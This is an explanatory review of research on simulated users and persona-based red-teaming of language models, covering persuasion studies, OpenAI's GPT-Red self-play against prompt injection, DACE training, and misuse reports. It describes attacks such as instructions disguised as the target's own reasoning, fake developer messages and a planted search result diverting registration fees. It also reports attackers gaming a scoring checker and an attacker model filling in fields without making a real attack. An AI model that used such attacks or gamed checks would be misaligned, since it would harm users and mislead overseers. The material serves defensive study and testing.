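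The airline study by Nakash and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the user's manner. Each type of customer pursued the same 20 forbidden goals, with four attempts at each. The plain customer succeeded in 34 of 80 attempts (42.5%), one who kept insisting in 38 (47.5%), and one who made increasingly emotional appeals in 40 (50%). Insistence and emotional appeals may have helped a little, but the differences are too small to be sure. The customer with a planned deception succeeded in 56 attempts (70%).

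The objection is therefore largely right about a persona's manner, at least for this agent. Some personas also supply a pretext for the request. A museum curator, for example, has a more plausible reason than most people to ask about old weapons. The objection is harder to assess for these personas because the X-Teaming ablations never removed the pretext. In the Pluralistic Behavior Suite, role play was among the most successful types of strategy against GPT-4o.

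Persuasion can change how a model responds to the same request. Jordan reports that Meincke and colleagues (2026) found in 126,000 conversations that seven well-known principles of persuasion raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. Jordan's own experiment tested a principle not among those seven, the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for less.

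Each of the experiment's 60 small requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution, such as which one best fitted an accusation. The larger version of each request demanded a complete ranking, declared it objectively correct and insulted anyone who disagreed. Each model received each small request ten times in each of three conditions: on its own, after a harmless factual question, and after the larger version. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model complied with the small request.

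| Target | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
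| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique more than doubled Opus 5's compliance and nearly eliminated Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a tester who tried it on only one would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, so a polite opening does not automatically make a model more compliant.

Retreating from the larger request increased compliance, and the insult in that request doesn't explain the increase. In a fourth condition, each model first refused an equally rude large request on a different topic, and all nine then complied less often than after refusing the related one.

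Jordan's results come from one narrow and fairly mild kind of request. When Jordan tried the technique on requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, no model complied significantly more often, and Opus 5 complied less. Many of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests of that kind to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models complied every time with 263 of them. A persona that turns a request for instructions into a request for an explanation may therefore get an answer because it asked for something less harmful.

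## Comparisons with human attackers and human users

A simulated attacker can match people in how many failures it finds or in how it behaves. One doesn't imply the other, because a simulated attacker can succeed with messages that no person would think of writing.

### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

In July 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a late-2025 indirect prompt injection contest. OpenAI removed the contestants' attack from each scenario, had a model write a new attack, and used GPT-5.1 as the target, as the contest had.

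GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well on average as the human contestants when prompted to write a single attack without access to the target. It did much better with a tool that let it try attacks on the target and see the results. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to use that tool, did best and clearly beat the human contestants.

Part of the gap between people and models may come from practice against the target, since practice alone raised GPT-5.5 well above the human level. A fair comparison would give people and models the same number of tries. GPT-Red had a further advantage because it had trained against OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5, which probably included the target. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat it while GPT-Red stays private.

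OpenAI adds that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The contest format favours the model because each scenario supplies the goal and the place to plant the attack, so a person who thinks of an entirely new way in gets no credit for it. An average success rate also doesn't show whether people and models broke the same scenarios. They do sometimes find the same attack. For example, GPT-Red and human researchers independently discovered at about the same time that they could disguise instructions as the target's own reasoning.

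Old human attacks are a fairly easy test for a new model. When OpenAI replayed the contest's attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario and succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. OpenAI notes that this exercise overstates what real attackers would achieve, because it left out the safeguards that a finished product would have around the model.

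### Customer service with 451 people

The best evidence on behaviour concerns ordinary customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 paid participants, who played the customers described in 165 retail and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent for both the participants and the simulators.

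The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers than the people. The table shows how GPT-4o's messages differed from the participants'.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
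| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The last column applies the study's formula to each row. If *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

so identical rates score 100. Zhou and colleagues combined many such measures into a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares their ratings of the agent.

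One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and was weakest in communication style, at 45.1. In a trial on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was given a persona prompt based on the study's findings about how simulators differ from people. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants were not real customers either. They followed a script and had no money at stake, so a traveller who has lost a fare might be angrier. The study also detected reactions by matching words, which cannot show whether a mistake by the agent provoked the complaint.

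Its survey raises a problem for τ-bench's automatic check of the final database as well. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and they rated 33% of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. Participants can misjudge this, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record, and the benchmark contains some errors. But the check is a poor measure of whether customers leave satisfied.

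### Results for different groups of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

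They also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers had grouped tasks by how many times the agent completed them in five runs with a simulated customer, and chose three tasks for each number from zero to five. The agent's success rate with simulated customers on this set was therefore 50% by design, and with the American participants it was 45.2%.

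The averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded in three of five simulated runs. The average error across the levels of simulated success was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks may be due to selection. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks were probably labelled impossible by chance. New simulated runs on the chosen tasks would have shown how much of the gap remained.

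The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with white speakers of Standard American English, completing 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6%. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% compared with 52.1%), although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The simulator was also less accurate for AAVE speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A simulator that represents one average customer would not show the difference between dialects.

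### Models trained to write as users

Developers train assistants to write the assistant's replies in a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's messages instead. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations, then trained the models to produce the next user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when to end the conversation. They built the larger version, UserLM-8b, from a Llama base model because starting from a model already trained as an assistant gave worse results.

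UserLM-8b's opening messages were about as varied as those of real users, and a detector of AI-written text rated them 80% likely to be human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant said it didn't know the answer. UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role 94% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 39% of the time and otherwise tended to answer the question itself. Larger assistant models were not reliably better at simulating users, and by several measures they were worse.

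The choice of simulator greatly affected the assistant's score. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% over 650 conversations with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't run the same tasks with human users, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with them.

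Some of the drop may come from flaws in the simulator. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the original task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also leave things out and change their minds, but an assistant can't be expected to solve a problem without the necessary information.

Training on general chat also didn't carry over to customer service. In the later study by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below the best ordinary models. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its trouble following a detailed role. A simulator can lower an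 agent's score without making the score more accurate.

### Profiles copied from real conversations

Another approach is to give an ordinary model a detailed description of how one person writes. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing documents. GPT-4o extracted a profile of the user from each conversation, covering knowledge, preferences, message length and habits such as asking for clarification. The researchers used these profiles to simulate the same users.

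The researchers compared the ratings that assistants earned with simulated users and with people, grouping the results by assistant and by difficulty or document type. Giving the simulated users profiles raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, where 1 means the same order. Profiles also shortened the simulated mathematics students' messages from about 90 words to 24, closer to the real students' 16.

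The profile came from the same conversation that the simulator was trying to match, an advantage that an invented persona lacks. For mathematics, the best profile described only how the person interacted, and adding more traits made the model worse at following the traits already in the profile. Writing style alone made little difference. Specifying a persona's religion and favourite hobby may therefore add less realism than noting that the person answers in five words and argues with corrections.

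People also varied more than a single typical user can represent. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of those cases only one reached the right answer.

None of these studies included people playing fraudsters or manipulators. They give good reason to doubt that a prompted model writes like an ordinary customer, but they cannot show whether a simulated criminal is too polite, too clever or not clever enough.

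### Practitioners who write their own personas

Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners use personas for red-teaming. The first two sessions lasted about ten minutes each. In the first, the participants rewrote three harmful requests by hand. In the second, they chose risk categories and attack styles from a menu, and a model wrote the new versions. In the third, which lasted about half an hour, they wrote personas, had the model rewrite requests in character, and edited the results. They thought aloud throughout and were interviewed at the end.

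Ten of the 11 people wrote a persona based on themselves, with details such as cooking, rock climbing or where they grew up. When they invented someone else, they tended to choose an expert with useful skills, such as a spy who had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. The personas based on themselves resembled the ordinary users in Deng and colleagues' automated experiment, while the invented ones resembled its experts.

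Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote as themselves. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." The only participant who never wrote a self-portrait preferred a fictional character. Inventing a character may be easier on the tester, but the resulting attacks may also draw less on what the tester knows first-hand. One participant thought most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it.

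The study is good evidence that experienced testers can use such a tool, and it suggests how they might use it. It cannot show that personas help them find more failures. Everyone did the sessions in the same order, so by the third session they had practised on two other methods, and that session was also three times as long. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the order problem and say that most numerical comparisons would have had too little statistical power. They also recruited the participants through their own contacts.

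Participants who edited more prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With 11 participants, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94. Each edit also gave participants another try at the target, and writing personas took time away from editing. The advice to keep improving a promising prompt is sensible, but a controlled experiment would have to confirm it.

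### Records of real attackers

Contestants, crowdworkers and professional testers aren't criminals, so records of actual misuse are a useful check on invented personas. Three of the 11 practitioners wanted the tool to include incidents their own teams had collected.

Published jailbreaks are one record of how human attackers work. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. It identified 131 communities and found 28 accounts whose users had kept improving their prompts for over 100 days. Many of these attackers borrow material and have plenty of time, whereas a simulated attacker usually starts from nothing and stops after a few turns.

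AI companies' misuse reports describe people with more serious aims. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. Much of the help they needed would have been harmless if an honest programmer had asked for it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators said they worked for a legitimate security company and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

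Simulated attackers such as X-Teaming's use false pretexts and work towards their goal in small steps. But the published examples of personas are nearly all individuals who want one forbidden answer or favour. They include a political strategist, a yoga instructor and an antiquities smuggler, but no organised team, no fraudster who needs hundreds of ordinary emails, and no impostor who wants help with a job. Even if the fraudster and the impostor were simulated, a judge that checks single replies for harmful text would probably miss them.

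Jailbreak collections contain only what people chose to share, and company reports cover only the users whom the company caught and decided to write about. Careful attackers are likely to be missing from both, so researchers can use these records to find kinds of attackers that a persona set omits, but not to estimate how common they are.

### When realism matters

A simulated attacker can expose a real flaw without being typical of real people, as can the customers that Sharma and colleagues searched for. If an agent leaks a password after reading a message that no ordinary person would write, anyone can copy that message. Deng and colleagues' participants similarly said that some prompts sounded nothing like them but gave them ideas for attacks.

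The search for an attack can be unrealistic too, as long as a real attacker could send the result. During training, GPT-Red often receives the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of text, which an outsider might not have, but the finished attack works without them. OpenAI rejects attacks that change anything other than material an outsider could plausibly reach, such as a web page or an incoming email. Without that limit, a test could report flaws that nobody can exploit.

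Realism is essential for estimating how often failures will occur. If *w*ᵢ is the share of users of type *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the rate at which the target fails with them, the overall failure rate is

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

A simulator can at best estimate the failure rates. The shares have to come from records of real use, not from a list of invented personas. The estimated failure rates can also be far off. With the easiest simulator in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent failed in 22.2% of tasks, but with people it failed in 36.4%. Over a million similar conversations, a forecast based on that simulator would miss about 142,000 failures. For attackers, the shares and the failure rates are both largely unknown, so a red team's success rate cannot be used to forecast successful crimes.

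Zhou and colleagues advise developers to use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field to see whether the ranking holds. Few would run the whole comparison with people because it is much more expensive. In the study by Dou and colleagues, a tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a simulated student.

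## Training experiments that use attacks to make models safer

A red team can use the attacks that work as training data. The simplest way is to pair each attack with a refusal and fine-tune the target model on this fixed set of pairs. Self-play also trains the attacker, so that it keeps finding new attacks as the old ones stop working.

### PCAP's attacks as training data

Morasso and colleagues built training data from 300 successful PCAP prompts, six for each of 50 goals. They paired each prompt with a refusal that named the harmful goal and the prompt's strategies, hoping that the target model would learn to recognise those strategies as well as the wording. For each of three small models, they trained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added while the original weights stay fixed.

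They then gave each model 400 jailbreaks and 400 harmless requests. Recall is the share of the jailbreaks that the model refused. Precision is the share of its refusals that were correct, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Granite 3.3 8B, recall rose from 0.36 to 0.99 and F1 from 0.53 to 0.96. The table gives the counts for each of the three models at the reported point in training where its F1 was highest. The last column shows the share of goals that PCAP reached against each model before and after training. The ranges cover three attacker models.

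| Model | Jailbreaks refused (of 400) | Harmless requests refused (of 400) | ASR of PCAP (share of goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 146 → 397 | 8 → 26 | 100% → 34–76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 107 → 346 | 1 → 2 | 100% → 97–100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 104 → 399 | 6 → 17 | 49–91% → 8–31% |

The 400 jailbreaks came from HarmBench's human-written collection, so the training carried over to attacks that PCAP had not produced. It carried over less well for Llama, whose recall reached only 0.86. The paper's text gives a recall of at least 0.96 for all three models, which contradicts its table.

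Refusals of harmless requests increased somewhat after training. Granite refused 8 before training and 26 after it. Further training raised this to 34, and the model caught one jailbreak fewer. F1 barely reflects the change because correct refusals also increased and precision stayed at about 0.94. That precision also depends on half of the test prompts being jailbreaks. If only one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, the trained Granite model would wrongly refuse about 65 harmless requests for every jailbreak it stopped. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions from a public dataset called Dolly, and requests that merely sound dangerous would probably be refused more often. Morasso and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to training only on harmful examples and recommend adding harmless ones.

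The second round of PCAP attacks was a harder test because the attacker could adapt to the trained model. Qwen resisted fairly well and Granite improved considerably, but attacks on Llama still succeeded for nearly every goal. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, training reduced the share of prompts that worked on the Llama model from about 26% to under 4%, but the search made about 82 attempts per goal, up from 29, and still reached 97% of the goals.

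These results also can't show whether the personas mattered, because Morasso and colleagues did not train a model on the same number of attacks from plain TAP. Any varied set of 300 jailbreaks might have worked just as well.

### How self-play works

A target trained on attacks collected in advance can only learn about tricks the attacker already knew, whereas in self-play the attacker has to find new ones. OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly on prompt injection. In one of its published examples of a round, the defender has to write a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp, using a web search for ideas.

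1. The program samples a task and a defender. It also picks a place for the attack, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as diverting the camp's registration fees to another bank account.
2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
3. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules, for instance that it has the right format. An attacker that breaks the rules gets no reward.
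4. The program puts the attack into the search result, and the defender continues its task from there.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the agenda sends the fees to the wrong account. The defender earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes a proper agenda.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the next round begins.

A defender that refused to read web pages would be safe from this attack, but it would get no reward because it would not finish the agenda.

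The rules matter because an attacker will exploit any weakness in the scoring. In one case, the defender's instructions banned unusual symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often use such ambiguous cases. A defender trained on many attacks like this might wrongly learn to avoid Chinese. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the reply would give an attacker nothing new.

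OpenAI ran smaller experiments to test whether training the attacker helps. The attacker started from an internal helpful-only model and the defender from a small GPT-5 model. OpenAI compared three attackers: one that was only prompted, one that was prompted and could also practise on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when it trained against the self-play attacker. Simple attacks, such as fake messages from the developer, appeared early, and more elaborate ones, such as text imitating the defender's own reasoning, appeared after the defender had learned to resist the simple ones.

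### From one defender to many

OpenAI's attackers often settled on a narrow class of attack when they faced a single defender, as the attacker trained by Perez and colleagues had, even though OpenAI's defender was learning too. OpenAI therefore had the attacker face many defenders, including some that were very robust to particular kinds of attack. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for weaknesses.

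In one test with nine defenders that were not learning, OpenAI took the attacks that had worked on one and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to the first defender. Attackers that trained against a defender that never changed did well against it but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

To train GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used its past models as opponents. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep following instructions and stay honest.

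### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-Red write a set of attacks and included them in GPT-5.6's training. Morasso and colleagues did much the same with PCAP's attacks, but OpenAI used a far stronger attacker and mixed the attacks with ordinary tasks. OpenAI had done the same with weaker versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 itself does not appear to have taken part in the self-play.

OpenAI ran its hardest tests on material it had kept out of training. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested the model on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each kind of task and all tasks in which an agent writes software. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every held-out set and 89% in the best one. These results are encouraging for attacks chosen for their strength, but at least one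 attack in ten still worked.

In the exercise based on the injection contest, each model since GPT-5.3 resisted GPT-Red better than the last, and GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. At that rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. GPT-Red also wrote the training attacks, so GPT-5.6 may resist its style of attack better than another attacker's.

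The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The smaller experiments are therefore better evidence that self-play made models more robust.

All of this evidence comes from the developer. OpenAI's paper lists refusals of legitimate requests as something it measured but gives no figure for them. GPT-Red also had less training on multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so the results mostly concern text planted in material that an agent reads. They are much weaker evidence of how GPT-5.6 would handle a fraudster who spends ten messages building trust.

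### Strategy collapse and forgetting

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied two ways this kind of training can go wrong. In strategy collapse, the attacker keeps using a few kinds of attack that have worked, so the defender learns to resist only those. In forgetting, the defender loses its resistance to old attacks once the attacker moves on to new ones.

When an attacker collapses during training, its defender can look safer than it is. This happened with MAGIC, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, whose defender had a low failure rate partly because it faced a weak attacker. After 300 training steps, MAGIC's attacker drew harmful replies from the defender on only 3.8% of 600 harmful requests, while DACE's attacker succeeded against the same defender on 16.3%. On four models it had not trained against, MAGIC's attacker averaged 14.3%, compared with 33.5% for an untrained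 attacker.

To measure collapse, Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles. The styles come from Rainbow Teaming. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attacks in cell *i*, the entropy

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₂₀ log *p*₁₂₀)

is zero when all the attacks are in one cell and reaches its maximum, log 120, when they are spread evenly. They speak of collapse when *H* falls below a chosen fraction of that maximum. For forgetting, they take attacks that once worked and subtract their success rate at that time from their success rate now. A positive average means that the defender has become more vulnerable to them.

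### Rewards for neglected cells and practice on old attacks

DACE rewards the attacker for filling the gaps in the grid. The attacker rewrites a request and declares which cell its rewrite belongs to. It earns the usual reward for defeating the defender, and a bonus of

(rise in *H* from adding this attack) / (largest rise that any one attack could bring)

with zero as the minimum. An attack in the emptiest cell earns a full bonus of 1, and one in an overcrowded cell earns nothing, however original its wording is. Dividing by the largest possible rise keeps the bonus from shrinking as the archive of attacks grows. If the attack fails, the bonus is halved.

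An attacker could exploit the bonus by declaring an empty cell but repeating an old attack. Yu and colleagues used a separate classifier to check 4,000 rewrites at each of three points in training, and its labels matched the declared cells 94% to 96% of the time. The mislabelled attacks did not earn larger bonuses than the others, so the attacker had apparently not learned to do this.

To prevent forgetting, the defender trains on batches of 64 new attacks and 32 old ones. For each old attack, the program records its successes *s* and failures *f*, and estimates the chance that it still works as

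(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*)

An attack enters the archive with one success, which gives it an estimated success rate of 2/3. The counts of successes and failures both shrink by 10% every round, so if the program doesn't test the attack again, the estimate drifts back towards 1/2, its value before any evidence. To choose which attacks to replay, the program draws a random value for each one from the range consistent with the evidence, then picks the attacks with the highest draws rather than the highest estimates. An attack with little evidence has a wide range and sometimes gets picked, so the program finds out whether the defender can still resist it. The program deletes an attack only after several tests have made it look harmless.

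Half of the requests that the attacker rewrites are harmless. The attacker tries to make these look suspicious so that the defender refuses them, and the defender loses reward if it does. PCAP's training data had no such examples.

### How robust DACE made its defenders

Yu and colleagues trained defenders from three small models. On 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, attacks against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.1% of the time before training and 6.8% after. The rate fell to 19.8% with MAGIC and to 44.2% with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

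The 6.8% is too low, because the judge was the same model that had supplied the rewards during training. When Yu and colleagues had two other judges score DACE's defender, the rate was 25.7% with each. They acknowledge that the near-zero rates do not hold with an independent judge. DACE's defenders still did better than MAGIC's on nearly every measure with the new judges.

Attackers that the defenders had not faced in training are a better test. With GPT-4o as the judge, TAP's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64% of goals to 33%, only slightly below the 36% with MAGIC. The success rate of the strongest attacker, which builds a library of strategies as it runs, fell from 75% to 43%. The gains were larger with Llama 3.1 8B, where TAP's success rate fell from 46% to 10%.

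DACE training gave limited protection against planned conversations. X-Teaming, whose attackers play journalists and museum curators over several turns, achieved 94.9% of 158 goals against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 79.1% after DACE. Some improvement is a good sign because the training used only single messages, but the model is still not safe against this kind of user.

The defenders answered about as many harmless requests after training as before. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen2.5-7B answered 94.0% both times. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90.8% to 89.4% on XSTest and from 99.2% to 96.0% on another set of 250. These losses were smaller than Granite's even though the tests are harder than PCAP's ordinary instructions, which suggests that training on harmless requests that look suspicious is worthwhile.

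Removing one part of DACE at a time shows that its two main parts solve different problems. The "old attacks" in the table are 4,000 attacks that the attacker had produced by about a third of the way through training.

| Version, with Qwen2.5-7B | Grid cells covered at the end | Old attacks that worked on the final defender | WildJailbreak ASR (share of prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
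| No bonus for neglected cells | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| No replay of old attacks | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Each row is a single training run, and the last column uses the flattering judge, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. The attacker used about a third of the grid without the bonus, and the defender failed on old attacks more than three times as often without the replay. The second result doesn't prove forgetting, because Yu and colleagues don't report how often those attacks worked when they were new. The defender may never have learned to resist some of them.

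DACE's lead in coverage also depends on the measure. During the last 15 steps, its attacks reached 88% of the cells and MAGIC's reached 46%. But their entropies were almost equal, at 3.46 and 3.38, which correspond to attacks spread evenly over about 32 and 29 cells, because DACE's attacks fell in some cells much more often than in others. The archive that the defender trained on was much more even, with an entropy equivalent to about 74 cells.

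DACE also produces a stronger attacker. Its trained attacker succeeded on 67.7% of requests against the four models it had not trained against, about twice the rate of the untrained attacker. Yu and colleagues have published their code.

### What a persona adds to a trained attacker

These experiments use three sources of variety. PCAP gives the attacker a series of identities, DACE gives it strategy labels and rewards it for using neglected strategies, and OpenAI gives it a range of opponents. None of the three studies compares these sources with each other, so any ranking has to rely on indirect evidence.

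The evidence for strategy labels is the most specific, because Yu and colleagues added the parts separately. Adding the grid of labels to MAGIC without the exploration bonus barely changed the success rate on WildJailbreak, which went from 19.8% to 19.3%. Most of the gain came from rewarding the attacker for exploring the grid. A list of personas might well have similarly little effect on a trained attacker that isn't rewarded for varying its persona.

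A grid can cover only the strategies that somebody listed. Personas often use several of DACE's ten styles, such as claiming authority or appealing to emotion, so a persona might add little to them. It could, however, supply a reason for the request that fits a particular person's life, and perhaps a plan that unfolds over a conversation. X-Teaming's continued success suggests that DACE's defenders had too little training against something of this kind, but that test combined personas, planning and extra turns, so it can't separate their effects.

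Training an attacker against varied opponents removes the need for a list of tricks, since the attacker can discover ones that nobody has named. But this requires models that are robust in different ways. OpenAI has several generations of its own models, while a small research group would have to borrow or train them. The attacks also stay varied only as long as the opponents have different weaknesses.

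A fair comparison would start with three copies of one attacker, all with the same computing budget. The first would get personas, the second strategy labels, and the third several defenders. Each would train a copy of the same target, and people outside the experiment would then attack all three targets, in single messages and in conversations. Including a fourth copy of the attacker with none of these aids would show whether any of them helps enough to justify the extra effort.

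Yu and colleagues describe PIA, a self-play method built around personas. The attacker creates new personas from those that have worked, and the earlier personas get some of the credit. The defender learns to give much the same answer whether or not a request comes with a persona. Yu and colleagues compared PIA's design with that of their own method but did not include PIA in their experiments. They note that it searches for the most dangerous personas and does not reward coverage, so it could in principle also settle on just a few.

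PIA's aim makes sense for requests that nobody should get help with, since a model should refuse a museum curator just as it would anyone else. It would make less sense for a question about safe drug doses, because a nurse and a worried parent may need different answers.

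## Tests of how well models play villains, with and without refusal training

An attacker model's skill matters only if the model will attack. Developers train most capable models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak looks like one. If the attacker refuses, or writes only a superficial attack, a vulnerable target can pass the test.

### When the attacker refuses

Morasso and colleagues encountered refusals from two models. GPT-OSS 120B would not rephrase harmful goals, and Llama 3.3 70B, as an attacker, consistently refused one of the 50 goals, which involved child sexual abuse material. That refusal limited Llama's maximum success rate to 98%, and PCAP reached 97.3% with Llama as the attacker, so refusals barely affected the result.

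Refusals were far more common in other studies. In preliminary trials for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-tuned models tested refused to play the attacker, which left only Qwen3 models. Llama 3.3 70B was among those that refused, although it had refused only one of PCAP's goals. Whether a model refuses therefore seems to depend heavily on its instructions and the goal.

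Llama failed in two ways. Sometimes it refused openly and ignored the required format, so the program could not continue. At other times it filled in every field correctly but never wrote a real attack, so the two models exchanged many messages to no purpose. The second failure is harder to notice than an open refusal because it can look as if the target resisted the attack.

If an attacker makes a genuine attempt in a share *g* of trials, and genuine attempts succeed at rate *a*, the measured success rate is *g* × *a*. An attacker that refuses 85% of the time and succeeds in 40% of its genuine attempts would produce a measured success rate of 6%, even though the target fails against 40% of genuine attacks. Counting refusals and empty attacks separately from failed attacks would reveal the problem.

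A model trained specifically to attack may still drift from its objective and sometimes refuse. The attacker built for *ADVERSA* did both in conversations of up to ten rounds. Its 10,724 training examples were all single messages.

Models with refusal training seem to have less trouble playing milder hostile personas. GPT-4o, which has its refusals intact, played the airline traveller with the imaginary insurance well enough to succeed in 70% of attempts. Refusals are most likely to spoil a test when the goal is seriously dangerous, which is also when underestimating the risk would do the most harm.

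### Heroes, egoists and villains

A model that agrees to play a villain may still play one badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured this with 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels:

1. moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean;
2. flawed but good characters;
3. egoists, who put their own interests first but aren't necessarily malevolent;
4. villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, who set out to hurt people.

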